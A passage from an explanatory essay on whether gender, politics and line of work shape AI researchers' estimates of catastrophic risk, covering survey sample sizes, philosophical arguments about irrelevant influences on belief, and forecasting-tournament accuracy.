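Women may also have more doubts about how much AI will change the world. In the PNAS Nexus study, women were six to seven percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what AI's benefits are, and they more often doubted that it would bring meaningful economic gains. A researcher who expects AI to matter less has reason to give lower chances of both a wonderful future and extinction, which is the pattern in the AI Impacts survey. She could also be less positive about AI overall, as women in Pew's survey were, because she sees fewer benefits to weigh against its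 everyday harms.

This explanation fits both expert surveys better than general fearfulness does, but it was worked out after the results were known. If it is right, women in AI will also give lower probabilities than men for dramatic benefits, such as very fast economic growth or a large rise in life expectancy, and the gender difference in estimates of extreme outcomes will shrink among people who agree on the chances of those benefits.

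## How far can these correlations be trusted, and do they discredit anyone's estimate?

Few expert surveys can show that a gap between two groups is real. Catastrophe estimates vary so much from person to person that chance can create a gap of several percentage points between men and women, or hide one. Differences in the kind of work people do can also create or hide a gap.

### What a typical sample can detect

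Consider an invented survey of 450 men and 50 women in which individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, close to the 23 points in the AI Impacts survey. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

√(25²/450 + 25²/50) ≈ 3.7 points.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of women. Doubling the number of women would reduce the standard error to 2.8 points, compared with only 3.6 for doubling the number of men.

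The gap between women's and men's mean estimates has to reach about 7.3 points to be statistically significant in this survey. If women's true mean were 5 points lower than men's, a survey of this size would miss the difference nearly three times out of four. A survey with the same share of women would need about 2,200 respondents to detect it four times out of five.

Small surveys also exaggerate the gaps they do find. If researchers ran this survey many times, the statistically significant gaps in the right direction would average 9.6 points, nearly twice the real gap. A striking result from a small expert survey will therefore probably shrink in a larger one.

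Some researchers have sensibly declined to make such comparisons. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) dropped a preregistered test of whether gender and sector affected survey answers because the sample was too small. Only 32 respondents said they were men and 14 that they were women. If they had given probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error on the gender gap would have been about 16 points.

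Politics brings a further problem, which statisticians call range restriction. If people in a sample barely differ in a trait, the trait can't account for much of the difference in their estimates. To see the size of the effect, assume that each step to the right on the 0–10 political scale lowers a person's estimate by 2 points, and that everything else affecting estimates has a standard deviation of 25 points. The size of the correlation is then

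r = 2s / √((2s)² + 25²),

where s is the standard deviation of people's positions on the scale. The political positions that Dreksler and colleagues recorded imply that s is about 2.9 for the US public and 2.1 for AI researchers. The last row of the table is an invented group with even less political variety.

| Sample | Spread of positions (s) | Size of correlation | Respondents needed to detect it four times out of five |
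|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 2.9 | 0.23 | 150 |
| AI researchers | 2.1 | 0.17 | 280 |
| Group almost entirely on the centre-left | 1.0 | 0.08 | 1,230 |

Politics has the same effect on estimates in all three rows. Among AI researchers, range restriction weakens the correlation by about a quarter, which isn't enough to hide a strong link in a large survey. In a narrower group, such as alignment researchers, it could hide almost any link. Reporting how many points the estimate changes per step on the political scale avoids this problem, but with few conservatives that number is still very uncertain.

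Published breakdowns can also contain mistakes. According to one table by Grace and colleagues, 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. Another table gives the same group's median as 5%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because if more than half of a group answers above 10%, the median is above 10% too.

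### Field of work can create a gap or reverse it

Even a large and accurate survey could give a misleading picture of gender if men and women do different work. The next table shows an invented field of 1,000 researchers.

| | Women | Women's mean estimate | Men | Men's mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 40 | 23% | 90 | 25% |
| Other AI research | 60 | 8% | 810 | 10% |
| Everyone | 100 | 14% | 900 | 11.5% |

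Women give lower estimates than men both in AI safety and outside it. Their overall average is still higher, because 40% of the women and only 10% of the men work in AI safety, where both groups give higher estimates. If women and men in the same kind of work gave identical answers, women would still average 4.5 points more than men.

Samples of AI experts often mix very different groups. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from about 2013 whose respondents included the 100 most cited AI authors and people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI. The conference attendees mostly did no technical work and were often critical of claims that progress would be easy. Field found most of his AI safety researchers through a single fellowship, so any difference between them and his other respondents may partly reflect how he recruited them.

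Comparing men and women in the same line of work would help, but it can also mislead, because many people go into AI safety already thinking the risk is high. If nobody joins with an estimate below 15%, a comparison within AI safety leaves out everyone below that figure, and the gap between the remaining men and women may be much smaller than in the whole field. Researchers should publish both comparisons, since the overall gap describes the people in the field, while the gap within a line of work is closer to a test of gender itself.

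### A different mix of people would barely move the average

Critics sometimes suggest that experts' average estimate would be very different if the field were less male. The change in the average would equal the change in women's share of the field multiplied by the gap between women's and men's average estimates.

Women can make up a smaller share of a survey's respondents than of the people invited. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they were 5.4% of respondents and 10% of a random sample of non-respondents, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found almost no such difference in a later survey. If women made up 6.6% of a sample and their mean estimate were 5 points lower than men's, the overall mean would be about 0.3 points lower than the men's mean.

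- Raising their share to 10% lowers the average by 0.034 × 5, or about 0.2 points.
- Raising it to 50% lowers the average by 0.434 × 5, or about 2.2 points.

If the field had equal numbers of men and women, the mean estimate would fall from 16.2% to about 14%. This assumes that the women who joined would think like those already in the field, which may not be true.

People who refuse to answer because they reject the whole idea of AI catastrophe could matter more. The informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that they might be a tenth of non-respondents, which at a response rate of 15% would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them put the risk at zero and everyone else would have answered as the respondents did, the true mean would be 14.8% instead of 16.2%. The headline median would still be 5%, because the true median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which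 is also 5%.

Interest in the subject can make a far bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, answering a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before the event, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. This was about 34 points above the AI researchers' mean. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the question also had slightly different wording and came more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

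### The case for discounting an estimate because of who gave it

Some critics dismiss high estimates as the product of a Silicon Valley subculture, and others dismiss low ones as the confidence of men who profit from AI. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" for this habit of rejecting what people report by attributing a bias to them.

Philosophers have developed a more careful version of the argument, which people can apply to their own beliefs. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose to study philosophy at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed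 Cohen that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. An argument that applies this idea to AI might go as follows. Suppose Priya, a researcher from a liberal family, puts the chance of extinction at 20%, but has good evidence that she would say 2% if her family had been conservative, even after reading the same papers. Her parents' politics have no effect on how dangerous AI is. Leaving aside the arguments in dispute, she has no reason to think that liberal families produce better judges of AI than conservative ones. At least one kind of upbringing must be leading people to wrong estimates, and it could easily be hers, so she should be less sure of her 20%.

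This argument is stronger for extinction forecasts because biases in them are hard to detect. People who forecast elections soon find out when they are wrong, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on existential risk is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. A bias could therefore last an entire career. Introspection does not help much either, because people often rate themselves as less biased than others, a tendency that *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) examines.

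The argument also gets some support from the 2022 tournament, where specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much. If their estimates came mainly from the arguments they exchanged, they would probably have moved more. But people can also keep disagreeing because they trust different evidence or start from different views of how quickly the world changes, and neither of these has to come from gender or politics.

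### A cause of a belief is not evidence that it is false

The simplest reply is that Priya's upbringing doesn't make extinction less likely. If her reasons are good, they remain good however she came to accept them. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in her position could count her upbringing as good luck.

Vavova thinks this reply goes too far. She imagines an experiment in which all participants read the same data about pet therapy, but half are first shown hidden images that push them towards one conclusion. The experimenters later reveal this, but not who was in which half. A participant who now believes in pet therapy can't reasonably say, "Pet therapy works, so how lucky that I wasn't primed." That participant has a 50% chance of having misread the data and should become less confident, even if the conclusion is true.

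The cause of a belief therefore matters only when it is evidence of a mistake. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it, so Priya can't defend her upbringing by saying that it led her to the right estimate.

Vavova rejects a stricter rule that people must prove their own reliability before they can keep a belief. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, since any proof would have to rely on some of them. So a critic who points out that someone is a man or a liberal also needs evidence that being either one leads people to misjudge this particular question.

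That evidence is missing for politics, because no published survey breaks down experts' catastrophe estimates by political views. In her story, Priya knows how her upbringing changed her answer, but real researchers don't know how large a correction to make, or in which direction. Even a known effect might justify only a limited change. If each step to the right lowered estimates by 2 percentage points, a researcher three steps left of the midpoint who gave 20% could adjust for the difference and give 14%. She would also need to justify choosing the midpoint, since people in the political centre have no special insight into AI.

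Some traits are relevant to how much weight an estimate deserves. A person who has spent years testing AI systems may give a different figure because she knows more, which would be a reason to take it more seriously. Her experience could also have given her a stake in one answer. To judge which matters more, a critic would need to look at her reasoning and her record.

### Disagreement and shared bias

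The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. On this view, Priya should be troubled that informed people give an estimate of 2%, whether or not they are conservative. Anyone who accepts this can ignore the correlations and focus on why experts disagree.

Vavova replies that a bias can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, the citizens' agreement would not make their beliefs more reliable. This matters for AI because most people who work on it are men, most are left of centre, and all chose to work on it. Any bias that comes with choosing this career could affect every estimate in a survey without producing a correlation, since the survey would include nobody who chose differently. Agreement between two groups of AI researchers therefore doesn't show that their shared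 background has no influence.

*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) may offer the most practical position. It describes "gray cases" in which learning what influenced a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. The worry is a reason to investigate further. For example, a researcher who noticed that nearly everyone she discussed AI with shared her politics could keep her estimate while asking people with other views to find the weakest step in her argument.

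### The argument applies to low estimates too

Every researcher has a gender, an age and a political history, so if these traits discredited high estimates of the risk, they would also discredit low ones, such as 0.1%. People who use this argument against only one side have usually already decided which side is right.

Becoming less confident can still affect the two sides differently. Take two people who estimate the risk at 0.1% and 20%. Suppose each decides to give the other's estimate a 10% weight and keep 90% for their own:

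0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 18.01%.

Both estimates move by about 2 percentage points, but the low one becomes 21 times as large and the high one falls by a tenth. If the two people averaged the logarithms of their estimates with the same weights, the estimates would become about 0.17% and 11.8%, each changing by a factor of 1.7. The effect of humility therefore depends on how people combine estimates, and philosophers' arguments about irrelevant influences don't settle which method is right.

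Critics can also try to discredit a whole survey by pointing to who funded it. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents about $50 each so that it isn't only enthusiasts who take part. This is partly an argument about motives, which outsiders can't check, so the survey answers are better evidence. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and the median estimate was still 5% among those who had given the subject little thought.

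### Which traits go with accurate forecasts?

A trait would be a good reason to discount someone's estimate if people with that trait made worse forecasts. The classic evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which analysed predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. Accuracy differed little between liberals and conservatives, or between optimists and pessimists. Style of thinking mattered more, with experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds doing better than those who relied on one big theory.

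Later research on forecasting tournaments supports this emphasis on how people think and work. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, summarised in Martin's *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), found that the most important predictors of accuracy were habits, such as how often forecasters updated their predictions and how long they spent on each question. Training in probability, teamwork, intelligence, political knowledge and open-minded thinking also helped. A 2023 review by Pavel Atanasov and Mark Himmelstein ranked past accuracy first among predictors, followed by closeness to the group's consensus, with tests of expert knowledge last.

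Martin doesn't mention gender, age or political orientation when summarizing either work. This omission is only weak evidence that they make little difference, because a short summary may leave out minor predictors and the researchers may not have tested all three.

The best predictors are also hard to use for AI catastrophe. Nobody has a record of correct extinction forecasts, and closeness to the consensus depends on whether the specialists' or the superforecasters' consensus is used. The tournament data that Martin analysed covered questions forecast at most 549 days ahead, whereas most catastrophe estimates concern events decades ahead.

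### The 2025 check on the extinction forecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a more direct test, because the same people forecast both near-term events and extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

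Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
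| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome about two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is probably much closer in strength to a single result.

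Expecting fast technological progress did not make forecasts more accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters on both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. The AI and climate experts were largely different people, so these results don't show how an individual's technology optimism affects accuracy, but they do suggest that neither optimists nor pessimists have a general advantage.

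The accuracy of people's near-term forecasts had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that near-term accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

A weak link could still exist. Even if all 169 participants were included, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also an imperfect measure of skill, which would make any real link look weaker than it is.

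The result undermines a common argument for low estimates, that superforecasters give them and are usually right. Besides, not all forecasters with good records give low figures. A reader's comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters. Thirteen of them gave an overall figure of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The superforecasters in the tournament gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by the same date. A takeover might not kill everyone, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

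The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but people who agree about that can still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
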